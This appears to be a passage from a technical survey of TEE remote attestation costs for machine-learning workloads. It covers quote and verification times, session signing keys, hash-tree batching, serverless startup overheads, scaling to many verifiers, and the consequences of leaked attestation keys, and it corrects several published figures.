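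A version based on elliptic curves, which works with smaller numbers, cut the hashing time by 47% in the distribution test. Its running time depends on the data, so an observer could learn something about the data from the timing. The group therefore recommends it only for public datasets and, for private ones, points to an alternative that is slower to build but has constant timing.

A prover whose data fit in protected memory should load them there. All the datasets in these tests fit, the largest being 5.5 GB, and with the data in memory the overhead was at most 2.6% for every job in the table. A prover with a much larger dataset would have to read it from disk, where the measured overhead is still modest for training and fine-tuning.

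The paper's abstract gives an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its tables show 11.24% for Llama on MMLU and 11.39% for a chat session of 50 questions with one attestation at the end. Measured as extra time over the baseline, both are about 13%. In the chat session, nearly all of the added time came from hashing the 15 GB model.

### A full round trip with EnclaveX

The times so far cover the prover's side. Schambach and colleagues timed a complete exchange for EnclaveX on a machine with TDX and an H200, from when the confidential VM began collecting its evidence until it received the verifier's decision. Over 100 runs, this took 1.16 seconds on average and varied little.

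EnclaveX then attests the individual application inside the VM, which took another 15 milliseconds on average. Software in the VM signs this second attestation, so the processor doesn't have to produce another quote. The paper gives an average of 14.7 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 151 milliseconds, but at least one of these figures must be a misprint, because 100 positive times with that average can't have a standard deviation above 147. The test application did nothing except exit, and a larger program would probably take longer to measure.

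Several parts of a normal exchange were missing or faster than usual. The verifier ran on the same host as the confidential VM, which removed the network delay between them. A local cache already contained Intel's collateral. The group also skipped verifying the TDX quote, because their pre-production system used a different root key from the one in Intel's software. The verifier ignored unrecognised GPU measurements.

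Skipping the quote check probably has little effect on the time, though it would matter a great deal for security. Network delays would affect the time more. Schambach and colleagues describe a cache only for Intel's collateral, so the 1.16 seconds may already include requests to NVIDIA's services.

### How long does the verifier take?

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on checking times, although it is mainly about attackers who steal attestation keys by attaching a device to a server's memory. TEE Anchor lets a verifier confirm that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, such as a cloud company with guarded buildings. The organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its processors, and the verifier compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence.

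For TDX, this added 5.2 milliseconds, or 36% of the time for an ordinary check with Intel's software. The ordinary check therefore took about

5.2 / 0.36 = 14 milliseconds.

For SGX, Sakurai used a remote verification service run by Microsoft. TEE Anchor added 5.5 milliseconds, or 4.5%, so the check takes about 122 milliseconds without it. Sakurai attributes the smaller percentage to the time spent communicating with Microsoft's service. The two tests used different machines and different kinds of quote, but both suggest that a verifier spends little time on the cryptography.

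In property attestation, TEE Anchor helps only if the prover doesn't control the building that houses the server. A company that tests its own model on its own server could still attach a device to the memory, and a certificate from the company itself would not reassure anyone.

Sakurai doesn't state whether the verifier already had Intel's collateral, and neither that study nor the EnclaveX tests compare checks with and without fetching it. As a rough estimate, if the verifier makes four requests in sequence, for two revocation lists, the firmware record and the quoting enclave's record, at 50 milliseconds each, they add 200 milliseconds to a 14-millisecond check. Sending the requests at the same time would add less, and checking a GPU would require more files from NVIDIA.

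Intel provides the design for a caching service that keeps collateral for all the servers in a data centre. The cache removes the repeated requests, but a cached revocation list doesn't include keys that Intel revoked after issuing it, so the verifier has to decide how old a list it will accept. With TEE Anchor, the organisation can also revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for Intel. Checking the organisation's revocation list took less than a millisecond.

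Verifiers also need software for each kind of TEE they accept. The open-source verifier Trustee, which EnclaveX uses, treats TDX on an ordinary server and TDX in Microsoft's cloud as separate platforms, and does the same for AMD's SEV-SNP. Each platform needs its own code to read data that may come from an attacker, and a bug in any of it could compromise the whole verifier. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) propose that the prover supply the checking program along with the evidence. The verifier runs the program in a sandbox and accepts its result only if the program's hash or signer is on an approved list. Once the program had loaded, TDX and SGX quotes took as long to check as they did in Trustee, and SEV-SNP reports took less than 3 milliseconds longer.

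## When does the startup cost stop mattering?

Startup falls to 1% of the total time once a TEE has worked for about a hundred times as long as it took to start. For an enclave that starts in 32 seconds, that is less than an hour of continuous use. A long training run reaches that point in a single job, while a service that shuts down after a few requests never does. Spreading startup over many requests doesn't reduce attestation time if every answer needs its own quote, and with a small model, producing the quote can take far longer than computing the answer.

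### The average cost per request

Dividing the total time for n requests, T(n) = S + n(c + a), by n gives the average time per request:

T(n)/n = S/n + c + a.

Only the startup term shrinks as n grows, because computation (c) and attestation (a) recur with every request. Startup makes up a share p of the total when S = p × T(n), and solving for n gives

n = S/(c + a) × (1 − p)/p.

For a share of one half, the last factor is 1, so n = S/(c + a). For a share of 1%, the factor is 99.

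The 2024 poster on Laminator provides figures for an example. Duddu and colleagues ran a small image classifier on batches of 100 images. Startup took 32.0 seconds, and each batch then took 70.1 milliseconds of computation and 6.6 milliseconds of attestation, or 76.7 milliseconds in total. Startup therefore equals the accumulated marginal cost after

32.0 / 0.0767 ≈ 418 batches.

| Batches | Answers | Average time per batch | Startup's share of the total |
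|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 32.1 s | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.28 s | 98% |
| 418 | 41,800 | 153 ms | 50% |
| 3,760 | 376,000 | 85 ms | 10% |
| 41,000 | 4.1 million | 77.5 ms | 1% |

These numbers look large because each batch takes little time. Whatever the size of a request, startup is half of the total time after 32 seconds of work and 1% after 53 minutes. If an auditor runs accuracy tests in one enclave, at 3.8 seconds each, startup falls to half of the total after ten tests and to 1% after about 950.

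The poster doesn't make clear whether the 6.6 milliseconds covers one quote for the whole batch or a hundred quotes. Single quotes took 5 to 6 milliseconds in its other tests, so a hundred could hardly fit into that time. However, the figure might be the average for each of a hundred quotes. A batch would then take 728 milliseconds, and only 44 batches would take as long as startup, which would seem to matter less only because attestation took longer.

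Even if many later requests bring down the average startup time per request, the first client still waits the full 32 seconds unless the operator starts the enclave in advance.

### Long jobs

A single training job can be enough for the startup cost to stop mattering. Startup was 6.6% of the total for the poster's training run and 2.6% for the longer run in the first version of the Laminator paper.

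The longest average startup in that version is 93 seconds. For any job longer than about two and a half hours, such as training VGG11, that is less than 1% of the job's time the first time it runs.

### A quote for every answer

A client who wants proof that a particular model gave a particular answer needs an input-model-output attestation, which is a quote that binds together the hashes of the model, the input and the output. In the CODASPY version of Laminator, Duddu and colleagues report that producing a quote for each answer added between 39% and 3,955% to the time of the same job run inside SGX without attestation. They averaged their measurements over 100 runs.

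The paper also tests signing in software instead of requesting a new quote each time. It reports an overhead of 0.17 to 1.17%, but these numbers are ratios printed with a percent sign, so the true range is 17 to 117%. For the smallest model, attestation added 0.88 milliseconds to a job of 0.75 milliseconds, an overhead of 117%.

Two of the percentages for hardware quotes are also wrong. The paper gives 55% for VGG16 and 82% for the larger LSTM, instead of 36% and 44%, because it divides the added time by the running time of the smaller model in the next column. The table shows the overheads recalculated from the published times.

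| Model | Job without attestation | Added by a quote | Overhead | Added by a software signature | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Census network | 0.75 ms | 29.7 ms | 3,955% | 0.88 ms | 117% |
| Larger Census network | 7.87 ms | 29.0 ms | 369% | 6.56 ms | 83% |
| VGG11 | 229 ms | 90.9 ms | 40% | 67.9 ms | 30% |
| VGG16 | 352 ms | 126.5 ms | 36% | 102.1 ms | 29% |
| Smaller LSTM | 54 ms | 29.5 ms | 55% | 11.1 ms | 20% |
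| Larger LSTM | 101 ms | 44.4 ms | 44% | 17.1 ms | 17% |

Software signing helps, but much less than the published percentages suggest. For five of the six models, most of the remaining overhead comes from the test program hashing the whole model again for every answer. For VGG11, this hashing takes 63 of the 68 added milliseconds. The exception is the larger Census network, where the signature takes longer than the hash.

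### Loading and hashing the model once

The test program also reads the model from its file for every answer. For VGG11, reading takes 222 of the 229 milliseconds in the baseline, and the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds. A real service would keep the model in protected memory, where the host can't alter it, so one hash at startup would remain valid for every later answer.

Without repeated loading and hashing, the VGG11 baseline is 5.79 milliseconds of computation plus 1.62 milliseconds to write out the result, or 7.41 milliseconds. Attestation then consists of hashing the output, which takes 0.50 milliseconds, and producing a quote, which takes 27.38 milliseconds. The overhead is

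(0.50 + 27.38) / 7.41 = 376%.

The table repeats this calculation for a software signature, which takes 4.40 milliseconds, and for one quote shared by 100 answers. The calculation leaves out the time to load and hash the input, which is negligible because a photograph in this test is about 7 KB and the model is 37 MB.

| How VGG11 runs | Without attestation | Added by attestation | Total per answer | Overhead |
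|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded and hashed each time, quote per answer | 229.4 ms | 90.9 ms | 320 ms | 40% |
| Loaded and hashed each time, software signature | 229.4 ms | 67.9 ms | 297 ms | 30% |
| Loaded and hashed once, quote per answer | 7.4 ms | 27.9 ms | 35 ms | 376% |
| Loaded and hashed once, software signature | 7.4 ms | 4.9 ms | 12 ms | 66% |
| Loaded and hashed once, one quote per 100 answers | 7.4 ms | 0.8 ms | 8 ms | 10% |

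Keeping the model in memory raises the overhead of an attestation quote from 40% to 376%, yet answers arrive nine times as fast. The percentage rises because the baseline time shrinks proportionally more than the attestation time. Total time is therefore a better basis than percentage overhead for choosing between these designs.

Loading and hashing VGG11 once adds about 0.3 seconds to startup, but the service saves that much time by the second answer. Hashing a large language model takes much longer. Chantasantitam and colleagues needed 27 seconds to hash Llama 3.1 8B and 227 seconds to answer 50 questions without attestation, or about 4.5 seconds per question. The hash therefore takes as long as six questions and falls to 1% of the total time after about 600. Gemma 3 4B is half the size but took twice as long per question, so its hash takes as long as two questions and falls to 1% after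 about 170.

### One quote for many answers

Duddu and colleagues suggest two ways to avoid a quote for every answer. One is to collect several inputs from the same client and attest the results together. The program puts a single hash of all the results into the quote's data field, so each answer bears only its share of the quote. With b answers per quote, the overhead for VGG11 is

(0.50 + 27.38/b) / 7.41.

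This gives 44% for ten answers, 10% for a hundred and 7% for a thousand. Increasing the batch beyond a few hundred helps little, because the program still has to hash every output.

Batching suits a client who has all the inputs at the start, such as a hospital that classifies last month's scans overnight. It works less well when inputs arrive one at a time, because at five requests per second, a batch of 100 takes 20 seconds to fill. The service could return each answer immediately and send the proof later, but the client would have to decide whether to act on an answer without proof. If the enclave crashes before it requests the quote, the answers in that batch will never have proof.

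Batches that mix requests from different clients fill up faster, but each client then needs a way to check its own result without seeing the others.

### Session signing keys

Duddu and colleagues also suggest a session signing key. When the enclave starts, it creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory. It puts a hash of the public key into the data field of a quote, which the hardware signs once. The enclave then signs a short record for each answer with the private key. The client checks the quote once and then checks only the software signatures.

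For this to be safe, the approved program must never release the private key and must sign only results it has computed. The client learns this from the enclave's measurement, so whoever approves the code must also check how it handles the key. Each record should include the model's hash, because the operator may load a different model during the session.

The quote also doesn't show when the program produced a later answer. A dishonest operator could store a signed answer and send it again, so each record must be tied to the current request, for example by a random number from the client. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a design that does this for a whole connection. The client sends a random number, and the service puts a hash of that number, a session identifier and its public connection key into a TDX quote. Every request then travels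 over the encrypted connection with a number that can only increase, and the session has a limited lifetime.

Limiting the key's lifetime reduces the damage if someone steals it. The thief could sign false answers on any computer, but only until the session ends. The limit also forces the client to check the hardware again, since a quote made last month can't show whether the machine has a security update released last week. Renewing the key every hour uses less than 0.001% of the enclave's time if a CPU quote takes 30 milliseconds, and only about 0.03% if the CPU and GPU attestations together take about a second.

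In Laminator's tests, signing in software took 0.18 milliseconds for the smallest model and 3.8 to 4.8 milliseconds for the others. The program signs a short record in every case, so model size shouldn't matter, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, measured 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds per participant in one application, using the same type of processor with TDX. If signing took half a millisecond, the VGG11 overhead would fall from 66% to about 13%. That is close to the overhead of producing one quote per 100 answers, but there would be no wait for a batch to fill.

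Duddu and He ran language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a confidential H100 to answer questions about private documents. A TDX quote for each result added 0.07 to 0.13% to the running time, while using a session key instead added 0.003 to 0.005%, about 24 times less. Both overheads are small because the computation takes much longer. The fastest model took 1.9 seconds per answer, and a second model took another 8.6 seconds to check that the answer revealed nothing private.

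Hashing each model only once saved far more time than the session key did. The hash took 58 to 65 seconds at startup, about twice as long as for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because it also covers the checking model. An answer that passed the check took at least 10.5 seconds, so repeating the hash for each one would have made the job more than six times as long.

A session key saves more time if each answer would otherwise also need a new GPU attestation, because an extra second would lengthen a 1.9-second answer by about half.

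The client also does its work once per session. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) describes a program in one of Amazon's Nitro TEEs that forwards questions to an outside language model. One attestation covers the key for the encrypted connection and the key that signs the records. Checking the attestation took less than 4.9 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and setting up the encrypted session took about 4 milliseconds. A typical request took 3.3 seconds, so even a client who asked a single question would hardly notice the delay.

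### What restarts the clock

The averages above hold if one instance handles all n requests. If the operator needs k instances to handle them, startup adds kS/n to each request instead of S/n. An enclave that takes 32 seconds to start spends 0.04% of its time starting if it restarts once a day, and 5% if it restarts every ten minutes.

A crash erases the session key and everything else in protected memory. The new instance has to load and hash the model again, create a new key and obtain a new quote, and every client with an open session has to check that quote. Storing the key on disk would avoid some of this work, but the key would then last longer and could leak from more places.

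Changing the model is less disruptive than changing the code. In Laminator, the model is an input file that the program hashes while it runs, so a new model doesn't change the enclave's measurement. The prover still has to load and hash the new file and repeat the accuracy test, because the old accuracy figure applies to the old model's hash.

A security patch for Python, PyTorch or the measurer script changes the measurement, so verifiers will reject the new enclave until somebody has reviewed the code and added the new measurement to the approved list. The Laminator prototype hard-codes this list, so every verifier would need a software update. This could take days, so it would not matter whether the enclave starts in 30 seconds or 90. Duddu and colleagues propose that a trusted organisation sign a certificate for each new enclave, so that verifiers could accept it without a software update.

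If the patch fixes a mistake in the accuracy calculation, the prover also has to repeat earlier tests. The old quotes would still have valid signatures, but the figures in them might be wrong.

### Services with short-lived instances

Cloud companies also offer serverless computing, in which the provider starts a customer's program when a request arrives and shuts it down when demand stops. The customer pays only for the time used, but the program may have to start up again and again. *TEEMATE* (2024) reports that a system creating a new SGX enclave for every request took almost ten times as long to respond as an ordinary serverless system and used 20 to 300 times as much memory.

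Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Serverless Computing*, measured a boot time of 8.3 seconds for a confidential VM on an AMD processor and 3.7 seconds for an ordinary one. If each request takes 0.1 seconds on either machine once it is running, the average time per request, including startup, depends on how many requests an instance handles before it shuts down.

| Requests per instance | Ordinary VM | Confidential VM | Extra time |
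|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 s | 8.4 s | 121% |
| 10 | 0.47 s | 0.93 s | 98% |
| 100 | 0.137 s | 0.183 s | 34% |
| 1,000 | 0.104 s | 0.108 s | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1004 s | 0.1008 s | 0.5% |

After 83 requests, startup is half of the confidential VM's total time. Comparison with an ordinary VM gives a more useful threshold of 920 requests per instance. Protection adds 4.6 seconds to the boot, or 5 milliseconds per request at that volume, which is also what a 5% compute overhead would add. Below 920 requests, the operator gains more from reducing startup, and above it, from reducing the compute overhead.

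The operator can also leave an idle instance running. If an idle second costs as much as a busy one, idling is cheaper than restarting as long as the next request arrives within 8.3 seconds, the time a boot takes. An operator who can't predict the next request could wait 8.3 seconds and then shut down. At worst, the operator pays for 8.3 seconds of idling and 8.3 seconds of booting, twice what they would have paid if they had known when the request would arrive. By the same rule, a service that spends four minutes hashing a 70-billion-parameter model at startup should wait at least four minutes before shutting down. Most operators should wait longer than this rule suggests, because it ignores the time users spend waiting.

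Memory limits how many idle instances a server can hold. An ordinary host can store one copy of a library or a model's weights and share it among several VMs. Niroula, Shan and Ding (2026) explain in *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* that encryption prevents this, because each confidential VM has its own key and identical data look different in memory. Fewer instances fit on the server, so more requests have to wait for a new one to start. In Sabanic and colleagues' tests, 500 programs in separate confidential VMs took up about 168 GB, compared with 8.5 GB in lightweight ordinary VMs. The hardware also limited the server to about 500 confidential VMs.

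Sabanic and colleagues simulated 30 minutes of real demand, with 4,000 programs and 3.8 million requests. The median request to a confidential VM took 489 seconds. Booting takes only 8 seconds, so most requests probably spent most of that time queuing for a free VM. When servers are this crowded, the formula for the average cost gives too low a figure because it leaves out queuing time.

Their own system, Hacher, keeps one confidential VM running and starts each program in a small isolated area inside it, using a copy of a Python environment that has already started. Starting a program took 2.4 seconds the first time, and later requests to the same running program waited at most 10.3 milliseconds. The median wait in the simulation fell to 5 milliseconds. Niroula and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement: copies of the same program share one confidential VM, and the operator removes some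 of the barriers between them. New copies then start faster, but the arrangement is suitable only if no copy needs protection from the others.

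## How does the cost grow with the number of verifiers?

A prover can use one quote about a fixed fact, such as a model's accuracy, for any number of verifiers, because anyone can check the same signature. The prover's work grows only when each verifier needs fresh evidence or its own secure connection. At 29 milliseconds per quote, a machine that signs one quote at a time would need about eight hours to answer a million such verifiers. A hash tree can combine their requests so that one quote answers them all. However, anyone with a leaked attestation key can mislead every verifier at once, whichever method the prover uses.

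### One quote for a fixed fact

Suppose a million people want to know how accurate a diagnostic model is. The prover runs the test once and requests one quote. For V verifiers,

prover's time = S + c + a, and verifiers' total time = V × v,

where v is the time to check a quote and S, c and a stand for startup, computation and attestation, as before. If a check takes 14 milliseconds, as in the TDX tests described earlier, the million verifiers use 3.9 hours of processor time between them, but each uses only 14 milliseconds on its own machine. If the record, quote and certificates take up 10 KB, sending them to everyone means transferring 10 GB, which takes 80 seconds over a connection of one gigabit per second. Any website can host the file, because changing it would invalidate the signature.

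Duddu and colleagues rely on this property when they call Laminator scalable. They argue that many verifiers can check the same digital signature repeatedly, and that a common format lets a verifier combine attestations from many provers. They report no test with many verifiers. Such a test would add little for fixed facts, because the argument follows from how signatures work, but it would be more informative for attested answers, because each client asks a different question and needs a separate signed result.

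Each verifier also needs collateral. If each sent four requests to Intel, a million verifiers would send four million. The prover can avoid this by attaching the collateral to the quote. Intel signs the collateral, so the prover can't forge it, but a dishonest prover could attach an old revocation list that doesn't yet include its own machine. The verifier should therefore check the list's date and fetch a newer one if necessary.

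Some verifiers may arrive long after the job has finished. Asokan's slides on Laminator and PAL\*M, *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, describe an "initiator" who chooses the job and sends the prover a random number. The initiator can then pass the evidence to other verifiers, who never contact the prover. The random number proves freshness only to the initiator, who knows when it chose the number, so later verifiers have to trust the initiator about the date.

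When a quote attests to the accuracy of a fixed model, its date matters only if the machine's attestation key leaks, because verifiers then need to know whether the quote was signed before the leak. The prover could prepare for this by publishing the quote's hash in a dated public record on the day of signing.

### A new quote for each verifier

A hospital that is about to send patient records to a server needs to know what the server is running now. It sends a random number, and the server returns a new quote containing that number. For a million such clients, the quotes take

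1,000,000 × 0.029 s = 29,000 s, or about 8.1 hours.

This wait is long only if the clients all arrive together, so peak demand matters more than the total number of verifiers. A million clients spread evenly over a day would arrive at 11.6 per second and keep the machine busy about a third of the time. If they all arrived within one minute, the operator would need about 480 machines to keep up.

More processor cores don't necessarily shorten the wait for attestation reports. According to *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), AMD's SEV-SNP issues reports one at a time, at about 4.4 milliseconds each. If 1,000 clients request reports at once, the last one waits about 4.4 seconds.

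Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more complete load test in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. Their system, TLSLatch, requests a new hardware report for every connection that uses TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections. It holds back the client's data until the client has checked the report. The server used a processor from the Chinese company Hygon, whose CSV technology protects whole virtual machines.

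As the number of simultaneous requests rose, throughput levelled off at 270 to 290 requests per second, both for TLSLatch and for an older design that also attests each connection. Generating one attestation report took 3.37 milliseconds, so a machine that generates them one at a time can't generate more than 297 per second. The close match suggests report generation set the limit. With 64 simultaneous requests, TLSLatch handled 271 requests per second, compared with about 3,075 for ordinary TLS.

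That is a loss of 91%, but the requests contained only 1 KB of data and needed almost no computation. A language model is much slower. The fastest protected B300 in Yin and Wang's tests generated about 5,500 tokens per second, or about 27 answers of 200 tokens each. Producing one CPU report per answer would not slow such a service much, but collecting new GPU evidence for each answer would, because a combined CPU and GPU attestation takes about a second.

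Before confidential GPUs existed, *Improving the Scalability of Platform Attestation* (Stumpf, Katzenbeisser and Eckert, 2008) found that a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, caused enormous delays when many attestation requests arrived together. It proposed three protocols to reduce the delays. *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* (2023) moved the signing of quotes to a cryptographic card shared by many virtual machines. One card produced 7,500 quotes per second before delays exceeded 10 milliseconds, but verifiers also have to trust the card.

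The table extrapolates from the measured rates to one device signing for a million verifiers. The time for the GPU machine covers a full exchange, including the verifier's decision, so it somewhat overstates the prover's share.

| Evidence | Source | Time for each verifier | Time for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDX and H200 GPU | Schambach and colleagues | 1.16 s | 13 days |
| SGX quote | Duddu and colleagues | 29 ms | 8.1 hours |
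| SEV-SNP report | *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* | 4.4 ms | 73 minutes |
| Hygon CSV report, under load | Gu and colleagues | 3.7 ms | 61 minutes |
| Quote from a shared card | *Scalable Attestation of Virtualized Execution Environments in Hybrid- and Multi-Cloud* | 0.13 ms | 2.2 minutes |

### Combining random numbers in a hash tree

A prover can answer many verifiers with one quote by combining their random numbers. Suppose four verifiers, A, B, C and D, each send a number. The program hashes each number, then hashes A's and B's results together and does the same for C and D. It hashes those two values together to get a single value, the root, and puts it in the quote's data field.

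Verifier A receives the quote, the hash of B's number and the combined hash for C and D. A hashes its number, combines the result with B's hash and then with the hash for C and D, and compares the outcome with the root in the quote. If they match, the hardware must have signed the quote after A sent its number, because nobody could have calculated that root without that number.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of verifiers it can hold. Since

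2²⁰ = 1,048,576,

a million verifiers need 20 levels. Each verifier receives 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, in addition to the quote. The program calculates about two million hashes to build the tree. If each takes a microsecond, the prover needs two seconds for the tree and 29 milliseconds for the quote, instead of eight hours.

The tree can also carry individual answers, so a service can put different clients' answers into one batch without revealing them. The program hashes each client's random number together with the question and the answer, and clients see other clients' hashes but not their answers. As long as every client keeps its random number secret, nobody can test a guessed answer, such as "yes", against the hash.

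*Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), a draft internet standard, describes a time protocol that already works this way. The server puts many clients' requests into a hash tree and signs the root together with the time. A response may contain at most 32 hashes, enough for about 4.3 billion requests per signature. The server signs with a temporary key that its long-term key has certified, much as a TEE can use a session signing key. Roughtime doesn't attest software, but the same batching method would work with a hardware quote.

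Verifiers can't do much better than this with ordinary hash functions. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (2026) proves that hash trees minimise the verifier's work among schemes that use only a hash function, which the proof treats as perfectly random. Some schemes based on other mathematics, such as the RSA problem, keep the verifier's work constant however large the batch, but they rely on stronger assumptions. They would save little here, because 20 hashes at a microsecond each take 20 microseconds, while checking the quote takes about 14 milliseconds.

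Batching makes verifiers wait. If the machine produces one quote per second, it spends 2.9% of its time on quotes, and the average verifier waits half a second for the next batch and then 29 milliseconds for the signature. At ten quotes per second, the average total wait falls to about 80 milliseconds, but quotes take up 29% of the machine's time. These percentages are the same whether a batch contains ten verifiers or ten thousand, although a larger batch needs a larger tree, which takes longer to build.

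Gu and colleagues tested a different kind of batching, in which one client confirms several of its own connections together. Every five seconds the client sends a list of its connections, and the server attests a hash of the list. Throughput rose from 271 to 2,894 requests per second, which is 94% of the rate for ordinary TLS. Each report covered 11 to 18 connections on average, and the oldest connection in a batch waited 4.4 to 4.7 seconds for confirmation.

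The client sends its data without waiting for that confirmation, so an attacker may read the data before the client learns that something is wrong. A list also suits one client better than many. If a million verifiers shared a list, each would download about 32 MB of hashes to check it, instead of 640 bytes from a tree.

### What the shortcuts require verifiers to trust

A hash tree reduces the work without adding a new party for verifiers to trust. Other methods either add one or rely on the approved program to protect a secret for longer. The table compares these methods for a million verifiers who all need an answer from the same TEE.

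| Method | Prover's work | Each verifier's work | Additional trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| New quote for each verifier | a million quotes | check one quote | none |
| Hash tree | one quote per batch | check one quote and about 20 hashes | none |
| Session signing key | one quote and a million software signatures | check one quote and one signature | the program has kept the key secret since the quote |
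| Verification service | one quote for each reusable result | check one signature | the service checks quotes properly |
| Cached collateral | unchanged | fewer downloads | the cache supplies recent revocation lists |

A million software signatures made with a session signing key take about eight minutes, at half a millisecond each, whereas a million hardware quotes take eight hours.

A verification service checks the quote and signs a statement of the result. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues describe a standard format for such statements, the EAT Attestation Result. The prover can obtain one statement and show it to everyone until it expires. The people relying on it don't need Intel's collateral or their own list of approved measurements. But if the service approves a faulty program, they all accept it.

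Some services let users check the service itself. Microsoft runs its Azure Attestation service in an SGX enclave, and the certificate for its signing key includes a quote for that enclave. Schambach and colleagues write that in EnclaveX, the service that checks machines and releases keys also runs in a TEE, and users attest it before they upload their security policy. A user can check such a service once and then rely on its decisions about many machines. Users then need to trust the service's operator less, but they still depend on the security of the TEE.

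A verification service saves much less work if every verifier sends it a separate fresh quote. Intel limits its verification service, Trust Authority, to 1,000 requests per five minutes. At that rate, a million requests would take 83 hours, about ten times as long as producing the quotes. A large customer might negotiate a higher limit, but sharing one result among the verifiers avoids the problem.

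Published load tests of verification services mostly cover many provers and one verifier, such as a cloud company checking its own servers. *CCxTrust* (2024), which describes a platform combining TEEs with TPMs, simulated more than 10,000 machines contacting one attestation server. No request took longer than 1.2 seconds, and verification took less than 0.3 milliseconds on average. At that rate, one server could verify a million pieces of evidence one after another in about five minutes. These results don't show how quickly a single TEE can produce evidence.

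*RA-WEBs* (2024) considers a case closer to a million verifiers, in which visitors to websites share one verification server. It argues, without measuring the load, that it would be modest because building the audited program from its source code is demanding but rarely necessary, and the server notifies users only when it detects a violation. This is plausible on a normal day, but after a violation the server would have to notify every registered user, just when a delay would do the most harm.

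### Cryptographic proofs

Secure multiparty computation scales badly with the number of verifiers because each verifier has to take part and, in the scheme that Duddu and colleagues cite, needs a new training run. If one run takes an hour, a thousand verifiers require a thousand hours of training, plus the extra work for cryptography. A TEE trains the model once and gives every verifier the same quote.

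A zero-knowledge proof works more like a quote: the prover creates it once, and anyone can check it without contacting the prover. Unlike a quote, it doesn't depend on a hardware maker or a secret key inside a processor. But creating the proof is slow. The 2023 scheme mentioned earlier needed 72 seconds per pass even for logistic regression.

By 2024, researchers could produce such proofs for neural networks. Asokan cites one system that took about 13 minutes to prove a language model's inference and another that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training iteration. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 iterations would take more than ten days. In the PAL\*M tests, Llama 3.1 8B answered a question inside a TEE in about 4.5 seconds, so the 13-minute proof took roughly 170 times as long. The models and hardware differ, and newer proof systems may be faster, but they would have to be much faster to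 close this gap.

When many people need the same zero-knowledge proof, the proving time per person can be small. Thirteen minutes divided among a million verifiers is less than a millisecond each. Such a proof could therefore be worthwhile for one important result that many people will check, especially if they don't trust the hardware maker. It is much less practical for a private answer to one client, because the full proving time is spent on that client alone.

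An accuracy test is also difficult to prove, because it contains many inferences. If each of 10,000 test questions needed a separate 13-minute proof, the proofs would take 90 days on one machine. A specialised proof for the whole test might take less time, and the prover could divide the work among many machines. Even so, a TEE is likely to be far cheaper, as long as verifiers trust it.

### When an attestation key leaks

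In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that allow someone with physical access to a server to extract secrets from its TEEs. Sakurai explains that on SGX and TDX machines, an attacker can obtain the attestation key and use it to forge quotes. A forged quote could name an approved program that never ran and include any accuracy figure the attacker chose.

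Every verifier that trusts Intel's root key would accept this quote until Intel revoked the stolen key. Sending random numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the forger can include them in the quote. A hash tree or an honest verification service would have the same weakness, since both rely on the hardware signature. The risk is greatest when the prover owns the server.

To recover, someone first has to discover that an attestation key was stolen, which is difficult because a forged quote has a valid signature. Someone then has to report the machine to Intel, Intel has to revoke the machine's key, and every verifier has to get the new revocation list. Intel's certificates link each key to a particular processor, so Intel can revoke one compromised machine without rejecting the others. Security updates also replace attestation keys, but an attacker who still has access to the machine could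 steal the new key too.

After a revocation, verifiers may no longer accept genuine results from the same machine. Repeating Laminator's accuracy test for VGG11 on another machine would take about 11 minutes, and repeating the model's training would take more than five hours. A company that needed a new proof for a 30-day training run would have to run the training again. A dated public record of the original quote could make this unnecessary, but only if verifiers were confident that the theft happened after that date.

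A hardware fix probably won't come soon. According to Sakurai, it requires changing the processor's memory encryption, and the older consumer version of SGX, which resisted this kind of attack, was discontinued partly because of its performance. Intel has responded with Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner signs a certificate for it, as in TEE Anchor. Intel's attestation software for SGX and TDX includes them. AMD has a related scheme that links attestation keys to registered cloud companies.

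These measures limit where an acceptable quote can come from, but a stolen key can still do harm. A prover that has its own server could instead run the accuracy test in a trusted cloud company's data centre, where the prover can't reach the hardware. The cloud company's staff still can, so verifiers have to trust the company's physical security.

Ownership certificates also still require little work as the number of verifiers grows, because the owner signs one per machine and anyone can reuse it. Another approach uses a TPM to show where the machine is. Sakurai cites 300 milliseconds for a quote from a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds for one from a physical chip. If each of a million verifiers needed a new TPM quote, producing them one after another would take between 3.5 and 6.4 days.

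### When someone relays a connection

A client can check a genuine quote from a legitimate server and still encrypt its data for a different, malicious machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines a TLS connection with evidence from a TEE. The researchers examined seven ways of linking the two, and none prevented an attacker from relaying a connection in this way.

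The flaw is rated high severity and affects systems including Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. This may prevent some mistakes in future protocols, but SC Media traces the problem to a more basic limitation of attestation, which checks what software a machine runs but not where the machine is.

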